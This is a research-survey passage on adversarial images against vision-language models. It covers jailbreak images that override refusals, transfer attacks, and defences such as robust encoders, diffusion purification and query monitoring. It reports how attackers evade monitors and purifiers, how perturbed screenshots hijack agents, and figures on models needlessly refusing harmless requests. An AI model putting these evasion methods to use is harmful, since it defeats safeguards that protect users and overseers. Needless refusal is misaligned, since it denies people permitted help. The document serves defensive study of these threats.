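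White-box attacks continued to work on later models. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) made images that each overrode refusals across many different requests, with success rates of up to 93% on some models. They also report transfer to architectures they had not attacked, adding to the exceptions described earlier. Safety training did not slow the attacks in Schaeffer and colleagues' study.

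Jailbreak images transfer poorly to other models mainly because those models process them differently. They transfer poorly even to models with little safety training, so their failure is not good evidence that safety training protects against them.

### Safety training with images

A VLM usually learns to refuse through its language model. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), developers routinely train language models on unsafe requests, but unsafe examples with images are much harder to collect. Refusals learned from text don't necessarily extend to images, and *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) showed that altered images could bypass them on several VLMs.

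Researchers have since built safety datasets that include images, and *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) describes three. VLGuard was the first designed for supervised training, in which a model learns to copy good answers. SPA-VL contains preferences between answers, for use in RLHF. MIS pairs each request with several images and includes reasoning in the answers, so that models don't just learn to refuse everything. These datasets teach a model to judge what a picture shows, which is a different problem from resisting a perturbation. ProEAT does address perturbations, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as adversarial training of both the connector and the language model.

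Even without an attack, it is hard for a model to judge whether a picture makes a request dangerous. The question "Can I mix these?" is harmless if the picture shows two fruit juices but dangerous if it shows two cleaning products. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) reports that models trained on existing datasets can miss a danger in the picture or refuse because the picture merely looks sensitive. Its dataset pairs the same question with contrasting images, so a model can't learn the right response from the text alone. Training on these pairs improved the balance between safety and needless refusals in three kinds of VLM.

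This kind of training could make misdescription attacks more useful to an attacker, although this is an inference. If a model refuses only when it detects cleaning products, an image that makes it detect fruit juice instead removes the reason to refuse. The language model would be following its safety training correctly, but applying it to a wrong description from the encoder.

Another approach changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. Researchers typically subtract the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and call the result the refusal direction, $v$. For a new input with internal vector $h$, the product $h \cdot v$ estimates how strongly the model represents the input as unsafe, and the system can add a positive multiple of $v$ to $h$ to make a refusal more likely. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* reports that its version, MARS, increased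 refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4% on Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, without retraining it.

An image can move $h$ along $v$ regardless of what it shows. Suppose harmful text scores 4, harmless text scores 0, and the system encourages refusal above 2. If adding any image raises the score by 3, a harmless question about a picture of a cake will score 3, and the system will push the model to refuse it.

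Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests, but a model that does this can still be jailbroken. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) describes both problems in InternVL2.5-4B, another open VLM. Commercial models also show a trade-off between safety and needless refusals, though at much lower rates. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Astra improved on both measures in OpenAI's broader tests, so safety can improve without more needless refusals.

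### Does longer reasoning help?

Models such as OpenAI's o1 write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which they could use to check a suspicious image. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) tested whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's models harder to attack. Most of their tests used text, but in one they showed the perturbed pictures from the Bard study to a version of o1 that accepts images. The model had to name the object in each picture, and any wrong label counted as a successful attack.

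*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks on o1 only a little, from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. The model also got better at labelling the unaltered pictures, so part of the improvement may not reflect resistance to attacks. OpenAI used special prompting in the image tests and included information about the possible labels. The pictures were also more than a year old and had not been made to fool o1.

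Results from newer attacks are less encouraging. O-Attack succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5.5 when the model reasoned more. Nie and colleagues asked the model to describe the image in its own words, so it had no list of labels to check against the image.

McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already extract useful information from the altered image. They tested this on 200 images from the Bard study, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The first three models in the table chose from 30 possible labels, and the last two from 1,000.

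| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered images: direct answer → with reasoning | Altered images: direct answer → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Light, encoder only | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Heavy, encoder and VLM | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
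| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

Reasoning gave a statistically significant improvement on altered images only for the two models with adversarial training. But this is weak evidence on its own, because FARE, which had that training, gained 9.5 points and LLaVA-1.5, which did not, gained 6.5, a difference of six images. The larger models support the hypothesis better, because they gained less from reasoning on altered images than on unaltered ones.

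The clearest example is the response of InternVL 3.5, a reasoning VLM, to an altered picture of a weevil. The original model's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout four times but concluded that it was absent, and the model gave the wrong answer. After adversarial training of its encoder, the model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. Across the full set of images, thousands of words of reasoning produced a significant gain only after this training.

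McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the three LLaVA models. They told the models to trust a written description over the image and repeated the description up to five times, as a simple substitute for longer reasoning. At the usual budget, the attack on ordinary LLaVA needed an average of 5.7 steps without the description and 7.0 with five repetitions. For FARE, the average rose from 18.8 to 27.2, and the attack did not succeed on Delta2 within 100 steps. At four times the budget, it succeeded on Delta2 in 25.4 steps without the description and 63.2 with five repetitions. A few dozen more steps are little extra work for an attacker who has a copy of the model.

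The evidence on whether reasoning protects against jailbreaks comes mainly from text. Forty people trying to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. But reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could rephrase harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues say this is because the rephrased requests were ambiguous, so answering them no longer clearly broke the rules.

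Their closest test to a jailbreak image used soft prompts, the vectors that Gupta and colleagues compared to images, to try to make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a maths problem. More reasoning helped the model resist in nearly every version of the test, but with enough unrestricted vectors the attack succeeded almost every time. If jailbreak images behave similarly, reasoning would make them harder to create but would not prevent them.

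Longer reasoning can also do harm. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it made open models more robust when the reasoning was hidden, but less robust when an attacker could read it. A simple model shows why this might happen. If each word of reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of $n$ words does so is

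$$1 - 0.999^n$$

which is about 10% for 100 words and 63% for 1,000. A refusal at the end doesn't help if the attacker has already read the reasoning.

Developers can also train a model to reason more safely. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward a VLM for reflecting on unsafe reasoning and correcting it. The trained model matched leading commercial systems on safety tests. This training could help a model that recognises what is in an image, but it doesn't fix an encoder that represents a dog as a car.

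### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers to prohibited requests that combine text and images. The rate was 97.5% for extremism, 98.6% for erotic content, 98.9% for self-harm and 99.9% for hate. GPT-6 Astra generally did better on the same kind of test. OpenAI describes the inputs as disallowed requests and doesn't mention perturbations, so these scores measure whether a model refuses when it can see the picture properly.

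OpenAI's other safety tests add little evidence about images. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would give prohibited answers in real use, but left out conversations with images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company ran all the safety tests for that release at the models' lowest reasoning settings, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning would help.

The largest recent improvement is in resistance to jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, including training against attacks written by other models. To check that Astra had not just memorised those models' methods, OpenAI had a model not used in the training write half the prompts in one group of tests. This is good evidence that refusal training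 can generalise to new prompts, but not that it protects against perturbations computed with gradients.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives less detail. It lists image-to-text safety as a change of −0.33% from Gemini 3 Pro, without the underlying rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on harmful requests, computer use and prompt injection, but none devoted to perturbed images.

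### Telling a refusal from a filter

Outside researchers test commercial models with images. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), for example, covers seven models and uses standard safety benchmarks and known jailbreaks. But when a system doesn't give a harmful answer, an outsider usually can't tell which layer of defense prevented one.

Suppose an input filter blocks a share $b$ of harmful requests, the model refuses a share $s$ of the rest, and an output filter stops a share $o$ of the harmful answers that remain. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is

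$$h = (1-b)(1-s)(1-o)$$

A tester who measures only $h$ has one equation with three unknowns. With no output filter, a system that blocks nothing and refuses 98% of requests has $h = 2\%$. So does one that blocks 90% and refuses 80% of the rest. If an attacker finds a way past the input filter, $h$ stays at 2% for the first system but rises to 20% for the second.

Error codes can separate some of these cases, but newer safeguards are harder to classify. OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. These classifiers depend on how the model represents the request. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when the system flags a user as potentially high risk. Two testers could therefore send the same image and get different answers, even with identical filters.

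How safely a model responds also depends on its system prompt, the instructions a company adds to each conversation. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production filters, the model gave harmful answers to 5.33% of harmful requests with no system prompt and 0.47% with the one from Anthropic's consumer app. The prompt also raised needless refusals from 0% to 0.34%. Someone who tested only the app could easily have credited the whole result to training.

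Companies already share some of what outsiders would need. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) breaks down the outcomes of prompts designed to produce prohibited images. With the main model, 77.0% led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a prohibited image that the safeguards missed. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, so they can isolate the effect of that training.

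A company could combine these methods by testing a model before and after safety training on the same images, with and without perturbations. It could then repeat the tests as it adds the system prompt and filters one at a time. Suppose training reduced harmful answers from 90% to 5% with ordinary images, but only from 90% to 80% with jailbreak images. The benefit of training, before any filters were added, would be 85 percentage points with ordinary images and 10 with jailbreak images. For misdescription attacks, the company could compare how accurately the two versions describe perturbed photographs of harmless objects. If safety training doesn't affect how well a model recognizes objects, the two versions should be about equally accurate.

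## Which defences hold up when the attacker knows about them?

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it and plans for it. Researchers therefore also test defences with attacks designed to get around them, usually called adaptive attacks.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is final, using knowledge of how it works. They also recommend trying several attacks and counting the best one for each image. If $c$ is 1 when the model still answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the accuracy on $n$ images under a set of attacks $A$ is

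$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} c\big(a(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 90. The model's accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 10% against both together, because both attacks fail only on images 91 to 100.

A defence must resist older attacks, but that alone does not make it robust, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Even researchers who try to design attacks against their own defences often do it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. They argue that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a search tool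 that partly automates it. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found 3.0 to 50.8% more adversarial images than the standard testing tool, and on the rest it did about as well or better.

In some of the tests below, the attacker has full access to the defended model, which makes them worst cases. In others, the attacker creates the image against a similar defence and then tries it on the defended model, which is closer to attacking a commercial system.

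### Vision encoders trained on attacks

The most direct defence is to train the vision encoder on perturbed images. FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, starts with an ordinary CLIP encoder $g_{CLIP}$ and trains a copy, $g_\omega$, on this objective:

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| g_{CLIP}(x_i) - g_\omega(x_i + \delta_i) \big\|_2^2$$

The inner part is an attack that searches for the perturbation that moves each picture's embedding furthest, and the outer part adjusts the encoder to undo that movement. The new embeddings stay close to CLIP's, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

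This works directly against misdescription attacks. If no perturbation within the budget can move a picture's embedding by more than $r$, then for any target picture $x_{tar}$

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x_{tar})\|_2 \ge \|g(x) - g(x_{tar})\|_2 - r$$

If an attack can move a picture's embedding by at most $r$ = 3 units, and the target's embedding is 10 units away, the altered picture stays at least 7 units from its target. But training only makes $r$ small for the attacks it included, so it doesn't prove that other attacks can't move the embedding further.

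An older method, TeCoA, trains the model to match altered images to the text embeddings of their correct labels, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) dropped the labels again and maximised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image's clean and altered versions.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put several of these encoders into LLaVA and attacked the whole model with full access. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The robust encoders were all trained against perturbations of up to 4/255.

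| Encoder | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 28.0% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the rest of the VLM also trained on attacks | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L learned from perturbed images and their captions at web scale, instead of starting from a pretrained CLIP encoder. This improved accuracy and robustness. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used a similar method with more than a billion image-text pairs, followed by training on attacks with budgets up to 8/255. It produced Delta2, the model that resisted McDonald and colleagues' attack for 100 steps.

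Training the rest of the VLM on adversarial images helps only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried this with ordinary CLIP as the encoder, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack was still zero.

Robust encoders also lose some detail. On questions that require reading text in a picture, LLaVA scored 42.9% with CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L. A company that sells document reading would notice the 11.9-point drop from CLIP to FARE.

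Other recent methods try to reduce this drawback. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that its method, R-Adapt, beat FARE by 10.8 percentage points on clean images and by 8.8 points under a query-based attack at 4/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports smaller gains at 8/255, beating FARE by 1.4 points on questions about images and TeCoA by 0.6.

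### Larger budgets and better surrogates

Robustness drops quickly when attacks are stronger than those used in training. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a version of FARE trained at 2/255 correctly classified 70.6% of clean images, 44.6% of images attacked at 2/255 and 18.6% of those attacked at 4/255. TeCoA held up more consistently on this task.

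Targeted attacks show the same pattern. When Malik and colleagues tried to force particular captions, FARE gave partial protection at a perturbation limit of 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, where AdvXLCLIP-L still resisted. Attacks on commercial models usually use 16/255.

At that budget, an attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of LLaVA that differed only in their encoders. Images made on ordinary CLIP caused wrong answers in the three robust versions less than 1% of the time. Images made on one robust encoder succeeded on another 24 to 35% of the time, nearly as often as attacks with full access to the robust encoders (33 to 36%). An attacker who guesses that a company uses a robust encoder can download one and use it as the surrogate.

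These rates probably understate the risk because the attack was weak. Even with full access, it succeeded on only 39.6% of images when the encoder was ordinary CLIP. A stronger attack by Malik and colleagues reduced the same encoder's accuracy to zero at half the budget.

Adversarial images don't always transfer between robust encoders, though. The three encoders in that test, FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP, are all adjusted versions of CLIP. Malik and colleagues also tried images made on FARE against AdvXL-H, a robust encoder with a different history. At 8/255, these images lowered AdvXL-H's captioning score only from 108 to 105, while a full-access attack lowered it to 44. A robust encoder may therefore keep much of its advantage if no closely related model is open.

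Robust encoders also help defend against jailbreak images. Malik and colleagues found that these encoders substantially reduced toxic answers under full-access attacks with perturbation budgets from 16/255 to 128/255, without any training against jailbreaks.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses one to clean images. It first adds random noise to the upload:

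$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x + \delta) + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

Suppose $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$, with colour values running from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 16 steps on the 0–255 scale shrinks to about 14, while the added noise has a standard deviation of about 57. The noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel. But averaged over a block of 10 × 10 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 5.7, so a perturbation that brightens the whole block still stands out. More noise would hide it, but would also erase more of the picture.

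Wang and colleagues tested eight kinds of processing, all in front of the same image classifier. An ordinary attack ignored the processing. The defence-aware attack computed its gradients through a simplified diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and averaged over random noise. It never used the target's own purifier. These are the success rates for five of the eight:

| Processing | Any wrong label, 4/255: ordinary attack | Any wrong label, 4/255: defence-aware | Chosen label, 16/255: ordinary attack | Chosen label, 16/255: defence-aware |
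|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 5.8% | 62.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 1.2% | 96.6% |

ContrastDiff and SSNI are newer diffusion purifiers. SSNI looked about as good as DiffPure against the ordinary attack but was nearly useless against the defence-aware one. When any wrong label counted as a success, the defence-aware attack succeeded on every image at 16/255, whichever of the eight processing methods was applied first.

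The attacker doesn't need the exact purifier, but needs a reasonable imitation of it. Attacks computed through a mean filter succeeded on only 7.4% of images defended with DiffPure. BPDA, which treats the processing as if it changed nothing, succeeded on only 15.8%, because DiffPure's diffusion model changes even clean images considerably.

DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack has fallen as attacks have improved, though the defence itself has not changed. Its developers reported 71.29% on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) argued that the attacks in such tests were poorly suited to diffusion models, and its recommended test lowered the figure to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) then measured 45.83% by using full gradients averaged over more samples of random noise.

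*CoDefend* (2025) reports that its purifier reduced one transfer attack's success on the open VLM BLIP-2 from 96.77% to 0%. That score calls for caution because *CoDefend* tested an existing attack, and DiffPure also looked nearly perfect against one. BLIP-2 answered only 45.16% of questions correctly after purification, so the purifier stopped the attack but didn't fully restore the image.

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the classifier behind the purifier. Someone attacking a commercial VLM would have to guess both the purifier and the encoder, so they would probably succeed less often.

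### Random processing

Adding random noise without a diffusion model takes much less compute. Malik and colleagues added noise to images before passing them to an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA. The model's performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. This held even when the attack used expectation over transformation to average over the noise.

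They explain the result by measuring how stable the embeddings are. Noise moved the embeddings of adversarial images much more than those of clean images, and mostly back towards the embeddings of the original images. The cosine similarity between the adversarial and original embeddings rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

However, Malik and colleagues say adding noise doesn't help against an attacker with complete knowledge, and they recommend it only as a practical defence against outsiders. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner completely defeated random resizing in 2018, which supports that caution. Noise may also be less effective against recent transfer attacks, because their coarse shapes survive it better. Malik and colleagues tested noise against full-access attacks on LLaVA, so their results don't show whether this is true.

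Sitawarin and colleagues cite evidence that small amounts of random noise impede existing query-based attacks in which the attacker receives only a label. An attacker comparing two nearly identical images can't easily tell whether the difference between them or the noise changed the answer.

### Watching for similar queries

A company can also look for the process of building an attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of each user's queries and looking for sequences that seem to serve this purpose. In a typical version, the system compares each new image $x$ with earlier images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and raises an alarm if

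$$\max_{j} \; s(x, x_j) > \tau$$

where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is the threshold.

This puts pressure on query-based attacks because they learn from small differences. Suppose an attacker estimates the slope of a score $J$ along one direction by moving a distance $h$ each way:

$$\frac{J(x+h) - J(x-h)}{2h} \approx J'(x) + \frac{h^2}{6}J'''(x)$$

The last term is the error, which grows about a hundredfold if the monitor forces the attacker to use images ten times further apart. Methods for identifying a system's preprocessing are vulnerable to the same monitor, since Sitawarin and colleagues' method depends on two images that differ by one step in one pixel.

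Attackers can also adapt to monitoring. Chen and colleagues themselves showed that an attacker can disguise queries by transforming the images. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found four monitoring systems highly vulnerable to attacks that adjust their queries to avoid matches. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that such attacks tune the direction and size of each change to keep the similarity below the threshold. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts if the monitor checks each account separately.

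Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which are naturally almost identical. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on detection rates for a general class of monitors, so better tuning can't remove the trade-off entirely.

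False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 10 of every million uploads belong to an attack, a monitor that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 1,000 false alarms, and 99% of its alarms are wrong.

Monitoring does little against a transferred image, because the attacker does all the optimization on surrogate models. The company receives only one image, which resembles no earlier upload. Monitoring would help only if the attacker tested many versions on the target, or if many people uploaded the same altered image.

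### Secret and varied encoders

An attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder has to guess, and a wrong guess can make the attack much less likely to succeed. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies images that lead shopping agents to break a price limit. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with a CLIP encoder, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. The paper presents these figures as rounded and preliminary, but the drop is large.

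Open VLMs already use different vision encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* lists CLIP in LLaVA, InternViT in InternVL3 and MoonViT in Kimi-VL, among others. Attackers respond by combining surrogates. On GPT-4o, the shopping attack succeeded 13 to 16% of the time with one surrogate and 41% with two. Adding two more raised this only to 45%.

Malik and colleagues found that combining a robust encoder with a weaker one gave about as little protection as the weaker one alone. At a perturbation size of 4/255, LLaVA answered 41.3% of questions correctly with the robust encoder AdvXL-G, 18.5% with CLIP and 17.9% with both. The language model used the vectors from both encoders, so an attacker could mislead it by corrupting just one set.

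A company could instead choose one of $K$ encoders at random for each request. If an image succeeds with probability $p$ on the encoder it was made for and $r$ on each of the others, its overall chance is

$$P = \frac{p + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With three encoders and $p = 0.9$, the attack's chance of success is 30% if it never transfers ($r = 0$) and 83% if $r = 0.8$. An attacker can also try again, which raises a 30% chance to 66% over three independent attempts.

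Encoder diversity protects a system only if the encoders have different weaknesses, and adversarial training can make them more alike. Wang and colleagues mapped which pixels each model was sensitive to. The maps of ordinary models had almost nothing in common, while those of robust models overlapped, mostly on meaningful parts of the image.

Robust models also make unusually good surrogates for attacking ordinary ones. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, a simple attack fooled other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time on average when made on an ordinary classifier, and 78.5% when made on a robust one. An open robust encoder can therefore help attackers even when the target has no such defence.

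### Protecting systems that act

A wrong description matters more when software acts on it. *AgentHijack* (2026) describes a computer-use agent, which works from screenshots, as a loop:

$$y_t = M(I_t \oplus \delta,\, b,\, h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

The vision-language model receives a screenshot containing an altered patch, along with the user's task and the history so far. A parser turns the model's answer into an action, such as a click, which changes the computer's state. To do harm, the patch must produce an answer that the parser accepts and that has the intended effect when carried out, which is harder than making the model misdescribe an image.

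Transferred perturbations can still affect the first stage. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) used CLIP surrogates and a budget of 8/255 to change which object GPT-4o recognised, for instance from an apple to an orange. This worked 65.8% of the time, and the paper uses such changes to influence which items web agents choose. Smaller perturbations may not transfer. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025), which tried to make models give incoherent or wrong answers, perturbations of about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale did not transfer.

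Having an agent reason more does not reliably protect it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on web agents that changed less than 5% of a page's pixels and succeeded 67% of the time. In some configurations, letting the agent reflect or explore several plans made the attack succeed more often.

A check outside the model should run after the agent chooses an action but before the action takes effect, and it should use information that the image can't change. For example, a shopping agent can read the price from the shop's database instead of a screenshot, and a warehouse robot can weigh a parcel as well as look at it.

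Asking a second VLM about the same picture is much weaker. In Jia and colleagues' main comparison, IAU-FOA misled GPT-5.5 on 69.6% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 82.2%. If both received the same altered images, it must have misled both on at least

$$69.6\% + 82.2\% - 100\% = 51.8\%$$

of them. The two models would often agree, because the attack pushes both towards the same wrong picture.

The agent's own memory isn't an independent source either. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) uses FOA-Attack to make adversarial images that target an agent's memory of a conversation. A later check against that memory could repeat the original mistake.

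The system can ask the user to confirm purchases, payments, deletions and messages to other people. The request should show the item, price or recipient from the data the action will use, not from the agent's summary. A person who sees a picture of a castle next to an order for cake has a good chance of noticing the mismatch, since the perturbation doesn't fool people.

An attacker who knows about the confirmation step will aim for mistakes that look normal, such as a slightly more expensive version of the right product. People also stop reading confirmation requests that appear too often. Fixed spending limits and a cancellation period would reduce the damage from mistakes the user approves.

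## How far can reported success rates be trusted?

A success rate depends on what the researchers counted as a success, which pictures they used and when they tested the model. These choices vary so much between studies that a percentage quoted alone is weak evidence of how often an attack works.

### What counts as a success

In the 2023 Bard study, an attack succeeded if the chatbot got the main object in the picture wrong. Li and colleagues argue that "main object" has no clear definition, so the judge's bias can affect the result. They used keyword matches and the similarity score instead. To match keywords, they used GPT-4o to search the attacked model's description for the words or close synonyms, and they checked a fifth of the results by hand.

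An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the original photograph shows a castle, and the target shows a child eating cake and has the keywords "kid", "eating" and "cake". The model describes the target as "A child eats chocolate cake at a birthday party" and the altered castle photograph as "A woman carries a birthday cake past a castle".

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
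| Main object wrong | Depends on whether the castle is the main object | Unclear |
| At least one keyword | "cake" | Success |
| More than half the keywords | 1 of 3 | Failure |
| All keywords | 1 of 3 | Failure |
| Similarity of at least 0.3 | Perhaps 0.4 | Success |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | Perhaps 0.4 | Failure |

M-Attack's published success rates vary widely with the criterion for success. On 100 pairs with GPT-4o, it succeeded 95% of the time at a similarity threshold of 0.3. Judged by keywords, it succeeded 82% of the time when at least one had to match, 54% when more than half did, and 13% when all did. On 1,000 pairs, its success rate was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 5.6% at 0.9.

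The rate was also 61.4% at a threshold of 0.4, and the rates at 0.6 and 0.7 matched each other. This pattern held for both attacks and all three models in that test, so the judge apparently used only a few distinct scores. Moving the threshold by 0.1 can therefore leave the success rate unchanged or shift it by 25 points.

Rankings of attack methods are more stable than their success rates. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the same order of methods at success thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but the gaps between methods can change greatly. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate was about twice AnyAttack's at a threshold of 0.3 and more than seven times AnyAttack's at 0.5.

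Human evaluators seem slightly stricter than the automated judge. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), an attack succeeded, by the automated judge's count, on 97% of images with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the 0.3 threshold. In human evaluation, the rates were 92%, 79% and 62%, respectively.

Another weakness is that the judge is instructed not to lower the score much for extra information in one description unless it contradicts the other. A model that answered "a castle, with a faint image of a child eating cake over it" would have described both pictures and largely exposed the attack, but the judge could still count it as misled.

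### Why 85.5% became 75.0%

IAU-FOA's average success rate was 85.5% on 100 pairs and 75.0% on 1,000 pairs, against the same six commercial models and with the same 0.5 threshold. How much of this gap could be due to chance?

For $N$ independent trials with success rate $p$, the standard error, or typical size of the random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 100 pairs and six models there are 600 answers, which gives

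$$\sqrt{\frac{0.855 \times 0.145}{600}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

A result usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate, which here means between about 83% and 88%. By this calculation, a drop to 75.0% is too large to be due to chance.

But the 600 answers aren't independent, because all six models received the same 100 altered images. If a pair happens to be easy, perhaps because the target is neat and centred, the attack will probably succeed on most of the models. With $n$ pairs, $m$ models and a correlation of $\rho$ between two models' results on the same pair, the standard error is

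$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}$$

This is 1.4 points if $\rho = 0$, 2.5 points if $\rho = 0.4$ and 3.5 points if $\rho = 1$. In the last case the six models always agree, so testing six gives no more precision than testing one.

The same worst case gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the 1,000-pair test. If the two sets of pairs are separate random samples, the standard error of the difference is

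$$\sqrt{3.5^2 + 1.4^2} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

The 10.5-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in only about one in 200 comparisons, so something else may have contributed.

Jia and colleagues' tuning on 100-pair tests may have inflated their reported success rates. For example, average success was 82.2% with 6 clusters of image patches, 79.3% with 8, 85.5% with 10, and about 83% with 12 or more. There is no obvious reason for 8 clusters to be worse than both 6 and 10, so some of this variation is probably noise. Choosing the setting with the highest result therefore tends to overstate how well it works. If six settings were equally good and each measurement had an independent random error of 2 points, the highest result would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

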